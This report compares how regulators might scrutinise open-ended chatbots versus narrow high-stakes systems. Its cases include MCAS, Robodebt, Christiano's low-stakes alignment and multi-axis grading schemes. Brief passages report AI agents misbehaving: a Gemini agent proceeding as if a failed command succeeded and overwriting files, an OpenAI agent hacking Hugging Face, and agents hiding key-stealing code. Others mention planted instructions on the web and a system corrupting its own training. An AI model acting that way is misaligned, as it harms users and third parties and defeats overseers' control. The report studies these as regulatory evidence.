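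The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Each "move" on Gupta's Windows computer then renamed a file to the same name, overwriting the previous one. Gupta couldn't get the files back, but they were only from a coding experiment.

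Lemkin recovered the valuable data he lost, while Gupta permanently lost files of little value. In both cases the harm depended less on the mistake than on what the agent could access and whether a copy existed. The request "clean up this folder" is low-stakes if the folder is backed up but high-stakes if it holds the only copy of a company's accounts, and the agent may have no way of knowing which is the case.

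Agents can also harm people who never chose to use them. In an incident discovered in July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. In November, California sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. Because the case concerns OpenAI's testing, it is weak evidence of how much harm agents do in ordinary use.

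### Two narrow systems with severe consequences

Official investigations have established much more about some failures of narrow automation. The following two systems each did one task with few inputs, though neither used machine learning.

The first is MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. It pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths to 346.

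Boeing had underestimated the stakes. In its safety assessment, the company rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Even when a system has a narrow task, its makers can misjudge how severe a failure would be.

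After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX. The United States cleared it to fly again after 20 months, with software that compares readings from both sensors.

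The other system is Robodebt, which the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each one.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging their earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, when they earned nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings aren't steady.

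When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this, which it agreed to refund. It also agreed to cancel the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

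Money could not repair all the harm Robodebt caused. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and concluded that there had been other such deaths. Stakes can vary even in a narrow deployment like this one, where a letter that annoyed one person was unbearable for another. But the faulty calculation was the same each time, so the government could stop it with a single decision, whereas a chatbot can fail different users in thousands of unrelated ways.

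### Why the totals can't be compared

| Case | Figure | What it counts | Did the system cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 million people a week | Users with signs of suicidal planning | Unknown |
| 737 MAX | 346 deaths | Everyone killed in two crashes | Largely, according to investigators |
| Robodebt | A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people | Debts that people didn't owe | Yes |

Only the last two rows measure harm. The first is the number of people who could be seriously harmed if the chatbot failed them, so its size doesn't show that chatbots are more harmful than MCAS or Robodebt.

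The denominators differ as well. The 737 MAX had made fewer than a million flights before regulators grounded it, so there was at least one death for every 2,900 flights. If a chatbot with 800 million users caused the same number of deaths, 346, in a year, that would be one for every 2.3 million users, many of whom would have had hundreds of conversations. A flight would therefore have been far more dangerous than a conversation. As with the EU's definition of risk, the comparison depends on whether we measure risk per interaction or over a year of use.

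People also notice some harms more readily than others. Every airliner crash gets an official investigation, while a bad answer from a chatbot may leave no trace outside the user's phone. In January 2025, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). Such a database can show what kinds of harm occur, but it will miss most failures that no journalist hears about. Rao and colleagues found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, and that both developers and researchers paid too little attention to them. They suggest that these harms get too little attention because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

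The cause of a death that follows a conversation is much harder to establish than the cause of a death in a plane crash. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so we would expect about 72,000 such deaths among 800 million people even if chatbots didn't exist. If a chatbot caused 346 more, the total would rise by only 0.5%, which nobody would notice in national statistics. Robodebt raised a similar problem. The department responsible told the Australian Senate that 2,030 people had died after receiving a notice between July 2016 and October 2018, but it had no record of why they died, and many would have died anyway.

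These totals also leave out the benefits, since lawsuits and incident databases collect cases that ended badly and there is no similar record of good outcomes. A chatbot may persuade someone to call a helpline, or explain a symptom well enough that they get to hospital in time. If chatbots prevented 346 suicides a year, we couldn't see that in the statistics, just as we couldn't see it if they caused 346.

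## Should open-ended, moderate-stakes deployments get more scrutiny than narrow, high-stakes ones?

Nobody knows yet whether chatbots do more harm than dangerous systems with narrow tasks, but regulators still have to decide what to examine. Without clear priorities, they can choose badly and not notice. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Julia Black recalls that a legal services regulator studied its own inspection patterns and found that its staff had spent most of their time in the summer months inspecting firms by the seaside.

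A regulator could reasonably defend concentrating on narrow, high-stakes systems, sometimes putting open-ended, moderate-stakes systems first, or examining both with different methods.

### The case for putting severe harm first

A regulator can prevent a death only by acting before the system fails, whereas a chatbot's mistake about a refund deadline can usually be fixed afterwards. An hour spent on the dangerous system can therefore provide protection that may not be available later. The case for giving that system more scrutiny is stronger still where rights are at stake. If harm to the core of a right outweighs any purpose a system serves, as Gasiola and colleagues argue, a regulator can't excuse that harm by pointing to thousands of chatbot mistakes prevented elsewhere.

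Older writing on risk supports a similar division. Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that it is usually better to learn from errors and recover from them. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, suggests that for some unlikely and poorly understood catastrophes, reducing the probability may work better than preparing to recover.

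In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano sets out exact conditions under which correction is enough. He imagines a setting in which no small number of an AI system's decisions matters much. All that counts is its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He proposed this setting for research rather than regulation, so that he could work on choosing a good objective for the system without also having to prevent rare disasters.

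When stakes are low, developers don't need to anticipate unusual situations. If users start asking for new things, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers keep training it on the new cases until it adapts. Each mistake does little harm, so the total harm during this period is small too. If this is right, scenario diversity matters much less in low-stakes deployments.

Suppose the system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, assuming that the system behaves well ever after. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train the system on what has just happened. Christiano's goal is to keep the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

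ρ × k × √T

Because of the square root, a hundred times as many decisions add only ten times as much to this limit, so the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. But the argument depends on several conditions:

- *No decision matters much.* ρ is a maximum, so a single possible catastrophe is enough to make it large.
- *Retraining comes before irreversible harm.* The damage that the system can do before retraining, ρ × k, must be small compared with everything at stake. The system also can't be able to corrupt its own training or seize resources before people respond.
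- *Developers can tell good decisions from bad ones.* The formal argument starts by assuming a perfect measure of each decision's value.
- *Training works well on a stream of new cases.* Mathematicians have proved a limit of this form only for a simpler class of problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, but doesn't prove it.

A consumer chatbot doesn't meet the first condition, because its worst failures are grave. A deployment called "moderate-stakes" because of its typical failure isn't necessarily low-stakes in Christiano's sense.

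Heavy use also lengthens the delay, measured in decisions. If the constant in the formula is 1, the limit is useful only when T is greater than k². Otherwise, it is no better than assuming that every decision goes as badly as possible. A system that makes 1,000 decisions between updates passes that threshold after a million decisions, but one that makes 10 million between updates needs 100 trillion. Actual losses may be far below the limit, but a regulator can't rely on the formula to show that a busy chatbot will correct itself with only small losses.

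### When correction comes too late

Even if each failure is moderate, a fault can cost a lot in total if it lasts long enough. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and a fault costs the user $50 in one conversation out of 10,000. Users lose $50,000 a day. If developers fix the fault in three days, the total is $150,000, but if nobody notices it for two years, the total is $36.5 million.

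Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a study of American and European laws and proposals, notes that AI harms may stay hidden at first, like many harms to privacy and public health. A person whose data leaks today may not suffer identity theft for years. Christiano accepts that developers sometimes can't learn which decision was best for years, so they have to train the system on their expectations instead.

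People may also fail to act on harm that is spread thinly. If a chatbot costs a million people $30 each, the total is $30 million, but hardly anyone has a reason to hire a lawyer. Kaminski describes this as a collective action problem, which is one of the usual arguments for having a regulator. Christiano imagines a more extreme case, a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. AI could still do great damage there if people couldn't understand the steps, because things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces".

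Correction also prevents little future harm if each failure is different, since fixing one fault then leaves nearly all the others in place.

Kaminski also points out that harm that could be put right may not be. Risk regulation tries to prevent harm across a whole population, and it usually doesn't compensate the people it fails to protect. Lawsuits can, but she expects them to work poorly for many AI harms, especially harms to privacy, because the cause is hard to prove and each loss may be small. Regulators also learn from lawsuits where their rules are failing, so regulation without them can become static. The states' cases against OpenAI may provide some of that feedback.

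She criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act for giving no rights to people affected by AI systems. The final Act lets people complain to a regulator and gives them a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. But the right to an explanation doesn't cover a user who lost money because of an ordinary chatbot's advice. People can therefore get less help correcting mistakes in a lightly regulated tier, even though the tier makes sense only if mistakes are easy to correct.

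None of this weakens the case for preventing deaths first. It weakens the assumption that moderate errors will take care of themselves.

### The case for examining open-ended systems more

A popular chatbot can do more total harm than a dangerous system with few users, as in the earlier invented example of two systems. Testing also leaves more of the chatbot's behaviour unknown. Industries such as aviation and medicine already have experienced regulators, so another examination may mostly repeat earlier work, while the first careful study of a chatbot's everyday errors might find much more.

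Additional scrutiny of a large risk doesn't always bring a large benefit. The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019) makes the general point that efficiency depends on balancing the "benefit-to-cost returns of regulating" risks, rather than the risks themselves. A regulator could therefore prioritize a moderate risk over a grave one that is already well controlled.

Black adds that small risks "cumulatively could have a reasonably high impact over time", and that regulators struggle to decide how much to spend on them. Staff also have reasons to exaggerate risks. Each division tends to argue its own area is high-risk because that brings more money, and officials fear something will go wrong while they are in charge.

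A regulated system may still have been examined poorly. The 737 MAX came under one of the world's most experienced safety agencies, yet Boeing gave MCAS a hazard rating that was much too low. Examining a narrow system again can be very valuable if the earlier examination relied on a bad assumption.

Uncertainty about a system's failures is a reason to examine it only if the examination can reduce that uncertainty, or if the regulator is willing to restrict the system until someone else does. A regulator who knows little about a chatbot's failures may still discover very little for each hour of testing. If a million different faults are equally common, for example, a month of tests will find only a tiny share of them.

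Oversight can also cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a safeguard prevents $1 million of harm a year but wrongly blocks one conversation in 1,000. With 10 billion conversations a year, it wrongly blocks 10 million. If each block wastes 20 cents' worth of a user's time, the total cost is $2 million a year. This cost rises with use, just as the harm does, but a single investigation costs about the same whether a product has a thousand users or a billion. Heavy use is therefore a much better reason to investigate than to add safeguards to every conversation.

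### How much precaution is proportionate?

European law already has principles for weighing such costs. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, compares the Act's tiers to the safety-engineering rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, some risks are intolerable, and engineers must rule them out. Others are tolerable only if engineers have reduced them to the point where the burden of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The smallest risks are broadly acceptable, and regulators can mostly leave them alone.

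Teichmann matches the Act's bans to intolerable risks and its high-risk rules to the middle group. He treats systems with transparency duties, including chatbots, as low or broadly acceptable risks. He argues that the cost of regulating minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters and video games, would far outweigh the benefit.

That is convincing for a spam filter, whose task and failures are familiar. For a general chatbot, whether it is convincing depends on whether we assess one conversation or a year of use, and on failure rates that are hard to estimate. Teichmann himself proposes matching controls to uncertainty as well as severity. On that basis, an open-ended system would need more evidence that its risk is acceptable than a narrow one with equally severe failures.

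The precautionary principle doesn't settle which deployments need more scrutiny. It allows regulators to act against serious harm before they have scientific certainty, so it applies most clearly to a chatbot's rare grave failures and gives little support to strict rules about recipes. It also doesn't specify how much discrimination or loss of privacy a regulator should accept, and Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for these. Kaminski warns that technical experts who set such limits can make political choices that look like engineering decisions.

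The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of the state of the art, which suits changing systems well. A risk that is acceptable today may become unacceptable once someone finds an affordable way to reduce it. A regulator could apply the same idea to chatbots by expecting every provider to adopt a protection that its competitors have shown to work.

### Different methods for different deployments

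Scrutiny can differ in kind as well as amount. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare single-function AI to a surgeon's scalpel, and foundation models, which can do many tasks, to a Swiss army knife. If an AI tool has one function, a regulator can often define a bad result, measure how often it happens and set a performance standard. The FDA's targets for the system that screens for diabetic eye disease worked this way.

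Proponents of management-based regulation argue that nobody can specify every problem with multifunctional AI in advance. Under this approach, the company must plan how to find and monitor risks, put protections in place, record what it changes and keep updating the plan. Government or independent auditors then check both the plan and whether the company follows it. *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) makes the same case against fixed barriers. The safety cases for automated driving follow a similar logic.

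The right method depends on the deployment as well as the model. Coglianese and Crum accept that a performance standard could work for a foundation model that only checks legal citations. They also describe a model that takes restaurant orders, which seems harmless until someone uses it to answer questions about life-threatening allergies as well. That change makes the deployment both broader and more dangerous, and a test of how well the model takes orders would not measure the added danger.

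Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain why certification before sale works better for drugs than it would for the most advanced general-purpose models. A drug is a definite molecule, so regulators know what they are approving and can combine results from thousands of patients. Researchers also know where to look for harm, even though endless things could go wrong in theory. For example, the liver breaks down many drugs, and there are established ways to measure liver damage.

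An AI model is less fixed, because companies can retrain it or connect it to new tools after approval. Its tests also tend to cover scenarios that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare these tests with the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Approval also requires a standard for passing. In July 2026, the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, complained about how the US government was vetting advanced models before release. It argued that nobody knew what had made certain models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The institute has long opposed this kind of regulation, but its objection is serious. Without a stated standard, a company can't aim for general safety the way it can aim for a set accuracy in detecting eye disease.

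AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) offers the best reason not to give up on testing open-ended systems before release. People knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If AI companies also had to produce evidence before they could sell, tests that look impossible now might improve quickly. A regulator could start by requiring good results in a few serious situations that anyone can foresee, such as conversations about suicide or medicine doses.

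The table compares methods for two of the example deployments.

| Method | Retinal screener | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive testing | Practical, because the task and the possible answers are few | Practical only for selected subjects |
| Certification before use | Works while the software, cameras and patients stay much the same | Goes out of date as the model and its uses change |
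| Limits on scope | Easy, because it can reject images that don't show a retina | Hard, because a refusal can itself do harm |
| Staged release | Useful after thorough tests, since early patients could lose their sight | Useful for finding common new faults |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Necessary, but a missed disease may take years to show | Necessary, but users may not notice wrong answers |

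Staged release can reveal faults before an update reaches all users, but it can miss faults that are rare or seldom reported. Suppose the chatbot with 10 million conversations a day first releases an update to a random 1% of users for a week. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would occur about 70 times that week, compared with 7,000 in a full release. But if users report only one failure in 100, there is about an even chance that nobody reports the fault during the week. A fault that affects one conversation in 10 million has only a 7% chance of occurring in that time.

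Limits on scope work best for products between these two extremes. A shop's customer service bot can pass every health question to a person, and a game character can talk only about the game. The company then has fewer situations to test. A general chatbot would lose much of its value under similar limits.

### Weak points of the mixed approach

Companies don't always keep their promises once they have permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator has the most power over a company while it is waiting for approval. Regulators who move scrutiny to after release therefore need a credible threat, such as the power to withdraw the product.

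Kaminski finds that AI laws and proposals make too little use of powers such as recalls, compulsory off switches, and thresholds at which a company must shut a system down. Another option is a conditional licence, which permits a product only for certain uses or with certain protections. That would suit an open-ended product well, because a regulator could allow general conversation while setting conditions for mental health or medical advice.

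The law doesn't always require these methods for the deployments that need them most. The EU's AI Act requires monitoring after sale for high-risk systems, many of which are fairly narrow. It has no such general requirement for a chatbot with only transparency duties, even though the chatbot's developers have more to learn from its use. The duty to report serious incidents, where it applies, doesn't cover ordinary wrong answers. These gaps support the neglect claim more specifically than the chatbot's low risk tier alone, though companies also monitor their products voluntarily.

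Management-based regulation has its own weakness, because the company knows far more about its product than the auditor does. Kaminski warns that flexible rules can let an industry gain influence over its regulator. Coglianese and Crum add that companies may relax their efforts if the government stops watching. A company could write an excellent plan and still measure only the kinds of failure for which its results look good.

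Narrow, high-stakes systems need monitoring after release as well as certification before it. Staff at one hospital, for example, had to turn off Epic's sepsis model when the pandemic changed the mix of patients. Open-ended systems also need some tests before release, but they should rely more on monitoring. Pre-release tests can cover most of the images a retinal screener will receive, but only a small part of what users will ask a chatbot.

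### Facts that decide a given case

A regulator with time for only one more examination can estimate how much lasting harm examining each deployment would prevent, combining the relevant facts step by step. This method doesn't apply to rights violations that the law forbids absolutely.

The table uses the earlier invented example, in which the narrow system's failures are 20 times as severe but the open-ended system fails about 13.9 times as often. The last three rows each add an assumption. The first is that people can undo 90% of the harm from the open-ended system but none from the narrow one. The second is that, without an examination, the open-ended system's developers would find and fix the relevant faults after half a year, while the narrow system's faults would last all year. The third is that the examination would prevent 5% of the remaining harm from the narrow system and 2% from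 the open-ended one.

| Harm over a year, after counting | Narrow system | Open-ended system |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and failure rate, per use | 0.150 | 0.104 |
| Number of uses (1 million and 100 million) | 150,000 | 10.4 million |
| Harm that people can't undo | 150,000 | 1.04 million |
| Time before someone else would fix it | 150,000 | 520,000 |
| Share that the examination would prevent | 7,500 | 10,400 |

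The regulator should examine the open-ended system first in this case, but the margin is small. If people could undo 95% of its harm instead of 90%, examining it would prevent only 5,200, and the narrow system should come first. The same would happen if developers fixed the faults after three months instead of six. If the faults stayed hidden all year, examining the open-ended system would prevent 20,800.

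Existing oversight can change the result even more. The 5% for the narrow system assumes that a competent regulator has already found most of the detectable faults. If nobody had, a first round of thorough tests might prevent half of the harm, or 75,000, and the narrow system would be a much higher priority for scrutiny. A regulator can find out fairly easily how many people use a product and who already supervises it. It is much harder to learn how long a chatbot's faults go unnoticed and how much of their harm lasts, and in this example either figure could reverse the decision.

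## How could a grade count stakes and scenario diversity separately?

A regulator who oversees hundreds of products can't estimate the preventable harm of each one before choosing which to examine. The regulator could instead use a grade with one mark for stakes and another for scenario diversity. Engineers and AI researchers have already designed several schemes with more than one mark, though few of the marks measure diversity.

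### Simple and complex parts in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. The car industry adapted it into ISO 26262.

Engineers first judge the danger, then give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A rarely needed function must fail less than once in 100 demands at SIL 2, and less than once in 1,000 at SIL 3.

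Engineers then divide the system into elements, such as sensors and controllers. *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance*, a paper from the safety certification company exida, explains that the fault-tolerance rules apply to each element separately. An element is Type A if engineers know every way its components can fail, can fully predict its behaviour after a fault, and have dependable failure data. Otherwise, it is Type B. A simple valve is usually Type A, and almost anything with a microprocessor is Type B.

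The type limits the SIL that an element can support, together with two other properties that Schneider Electric's *Hardware Fault Tolerance (HFT) and Safe Failure Fraction (SFF)* describes. Hardware fault tolerance is the ability to keep working despite faults, usually because there is a spare. The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are safe, and the standard also counts dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. On one of the standard's two routes, the highest permitted levels are:

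| Safe failure fraction | Type A, no spare | Type A, one spare | Type B, no spare | Type B, one spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to under 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to under 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

For example, suppose a function needs SIL 2 and each of its elements has a safe failure fraction of 75%. A Type A valve can be used alone, but a Type B controller needs a spare. The danger is the same for both, but the rule is stricter for the controller because engineers know less about how it can fail. At 99% the same rule applies to both, so a company can make up for complexity with better fault detection.

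Type B describes what happens inside a component, not the diversity of scenarios it faces, so a chip that reads gas meters would be Type B just like a chip in a driverless taxi. But the standard does show that a grade can keep danger and uncertainty separate. The danger determines how reliable the function must be, and the uncertainty determines what engineers must do before anyone relies on it.

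### Grading one drone operation at a time

Aviation authorities grade many drone flights with SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The unit they grade is an operation, meaning a particular drone flying in a particular place for a stated purpose. In version 2.5, from 2024, the main steps are:

1. The operator describes the flight, including the area, the height and the drone.
2. The operator finds the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people per square kilometre below.
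3. Protections such as a parachute can lower that class.
4. The operator finds the air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft.
5. The two classes together give a level from I to VI, which determines how strictly the operator must prove things like maintenance and crew training.
6. The operator must show that the drone will stay inside its planned area, with stricter proof if there are crowds or busy airspace next to it.

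A two-metre drone flying over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre has a ground risk class of 4, which a good parachute lowers to 3. With air risk class b, the operation is at level II. Over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone's ground risk class is 6, or 5 with the parachute. With air risk class c, which is usual for low-level airspace over towns, the operation is at level IV.

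SORA measures who might be hit, which mostly reflects stakes and exposure. It gives the same level to an operator who surveys one field every day and an operator who surveys a different, equally empty field every day. The second operator will still encounter more kinds of power line, livestock and terrain.

SORA does limit scenario diversity, however, because the operator has to write down the conditions of the flight and prove that the drone will stay within them. A new kind of operation needs a new assessment, whereas a chatbot's users can start a new kind of conversation without approval.

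### Risk scenarios instead of fixed categories

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, propose something similar for the EU's AI Act, whose drafts they studied. They would keep the Act's four tiers but assign them to scenarios, so one system could be high-risk in one setting and minimal-risk in another. Their method comes from research on climate risk and has four components:

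- *Hazard* is the source of possible harm, such as poor training data.
- *Exposure* is what the hazard could damage, including people, property and rights. (Car safety engineers use the word for how often a situation arises.)
- *Vulnerability* is what makes those people or things easy to harm.
- *Response* is whatever already reduces the risk, such as human oversight or a law on data quality.

These factors can reinforce one another. In the worked example, a court uses AI to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Outdated data are a hazard, and they do more damage if the system is too opaque for anyone to notice the errors. A judge who doesn't understand the system's limits makes the defendant more vulnerable. One response is a rule against using postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

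The assessor uses these factors to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and looks up the tier in a table. A second step tests whether the tier is proportionate. Novelli and colleagues give numbers to how much a tier interferes with the system's purpose (I), how important it is to protect a competing principle in this case (C), and the general weight of each side (Wₓ and Wᵧ). They then calculate

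W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

and suggest that the tier is acceptable if the result is between 1 and 4. For the reoffending system, they put a ban's interference with public safety at 16 and set the other three numbers to 4, which gives exactly 4. If the general weight of the competing principle, criminal culpability, were 2 instead, the result would be 8 and the ban would be too strict. The verdict therefore depends heavily on numbers that have no agreed source.

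The method could separate cases that the Act's list treats alike, such as a credit scorer for one town and a credit scorer for 27 countries, because the people exposed and their vulnerabilities would differ. Novelli and colleagues also see scenarios as the only way to avoid treating all general-purpose AI the same. But the method is hardest to use for general-purpose AI, because someone has to build each scenario and the method has no term for the scenarios that nobody built. An assessor could produce ten careful scenarios for a chatbot without learning how much of its use they represent.

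### Profiles and factors for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an AI agent from 0 to 5 on each of four properties instead of giving it a single grade. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much it can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, physical, or reached only through people. Goal complexity is how elaborate a goal it can pursue, and generality is how many areas of work it can handle. They apply the scales to four systems, including two older chat models and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

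| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo's car scores higher than ChatGPT on efficacy and lower on generality, so ranking systems by efficacy would give a different order than ranking them by generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest different duties for each property. Agents with high autonomy need continuous monitoring and a way to override them, and those with high efficacy need thorough safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to check that an agent is doing what people want. High generality may require rules that cover several industries, because people can use the agent in contexts nobody anticipated.

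Efficacy and generality don't quite match stakes and scenario diversity. Generality counts areas of work, and driving is one area, so the car's score of 2 doesn't reflect the variety of a city's streets. A shuttle on an enclosed track could score nearly as high. A chatbot gets a fairly low efficacy rating because a person has to act on its words, yet a bad reply to someone who is suicidal can be as serious as a crash. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy levels only as a rough guide that others should refine. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) has a similar list, with separate entries for the complexity of an agent's decisions and its potential impact.

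Singapore's government has published a more practical version. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, is guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It defines risk as a function of impact and likelihood and lists the factors that affect each. IMDA added to the lists in version 1.5, published in May:

| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
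|---|---|
| How much error the field tolerates | How freely the agent plans its own work |
| Access to sensitive data | How complex the task is |
| Ability to send data to outside systems or disrupt them | Contact with outside systems, which may contain untrusted material |
| Range of actions, and whether it can change data or only read them | Whether another company supplies or runs the agent |
| Whether people can reverse its actions | How complex the whole system is |

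IMDA splits scenario diversity between its impact and likelihood columns. It counts a wide range of actions under impact, because an agent with more tools can do more damage. It counts access to the open web under likelihood, mainly because attackers can plant instructions there. An agent that only answers questions, but takes them from the general public, would score low on several of these factors. IMDA doesn't say how to weigh the factors, so two companies could use the same lists and reach different conclusions.

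In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent. Each agent then has less variety to handle and can do less damage. But IMDA warns that agents can misunderstand one another or pass on mistakes, and that testing each agent alone won't predict how the group behaves. Dividing a broad task therefore moves some of the difficulty to how the agents work together.

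### Scoring real agents on two scales

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that a developer can score real use on separate scales. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from customers who build on its models. Its Claude model scored each call separately for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

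| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The scores differ widely. An agent that sends meeting reminders works almost alone but can do little harm, while an agent that moves chemicals follows detailed instructions in a dangerous task. A single scale would have to rank one above the other, and readers couldn't work out why.

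Most of the actions carried little risk. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. People were involved in 67% of calls for highly complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest.

Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as exact measurements. Claude often classified actions as involving a human when none was involved, so the true share is probably below 73%. Many of the riskiest actions, including the key theft, may have been security tests. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, an agent that edits a file 500 times counts far more than one that makes a single large payment.

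Neither scale measures diversity, but the same data could provide a measure, since Anthropic had already sorted the calls into groups. It found that software engineering made up nearly half of the calls and no other field made up more than a few percent.

### Four ways to measure diversity

The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share, which uses the kinds that appear only once in a log, is the measure most closely connected to what tests miss. Its main weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as a kind.

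Suppose a chatbot company sorts 10,000 requests into 200 subjects, such as cooking and health, and five subjects appear only once. The unseen share is 0.05%, and the chatbot looks narrower than most meter readers. If the company instead sorts the same requests by what the user needs to know, such as whether two medicines are safe together, it might find 4,000 kinds, 2,000 of which appear only once. The unseen share is then 20%. A company could therefore lower its grade by choosing the coarsest categories that a regulator will accept, which would be a form of the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe.

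A regulator could prevent that by publishing one set of sorting rules for each type of product. It could also test the rules. If a system passes some cases of one kind and fails others, that kind is probably too broad. But the test can't fully determine whether a kind is too broad, because models respond differently to rewordings that people consider identical.

Privacy protections can also distort the estimate of the unseen share. Anthropic leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, which protects people who do something unusual, but the estimate depends on those groups. If a company removes every kind that appears fewer than ten times, no kind appears once, and the estimate falls to zero. Someone with access to the full log would have to calculate the figure before the company removes anything, and a new product has no log to calculate it from.

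*The effective number of kinds.* The unseen share doesn't show how evenly use is spread. Ecologists measure evenness among species with a formula that would also work for a log:

D = 1 / Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of use that belongs to kind k. If ten kinds are equally common, D is 10. Suppose that software makes up 50% of an agent's work and ten other fields make up 5% each. There are eleven fields, but D is only about 3.6, because one field dominates. Developers of such an agent can make a lot of progress by concentrating on software. The formula almost ignores rare kinds, however, since the square of a tiny share is close to zero. A chatbot could have a low D and still receive thousands of unusual requests.

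*Coverage of a written operating domain.* A company can list the conditions in which its system should work and report how many it has tested, as carmakers do with an ODD. Six conditions with four possible values each, such as four kinds of weather, have 4,096 combinations. Testing all of them may be impractical, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. Regulators can use this measure before a product has any users.

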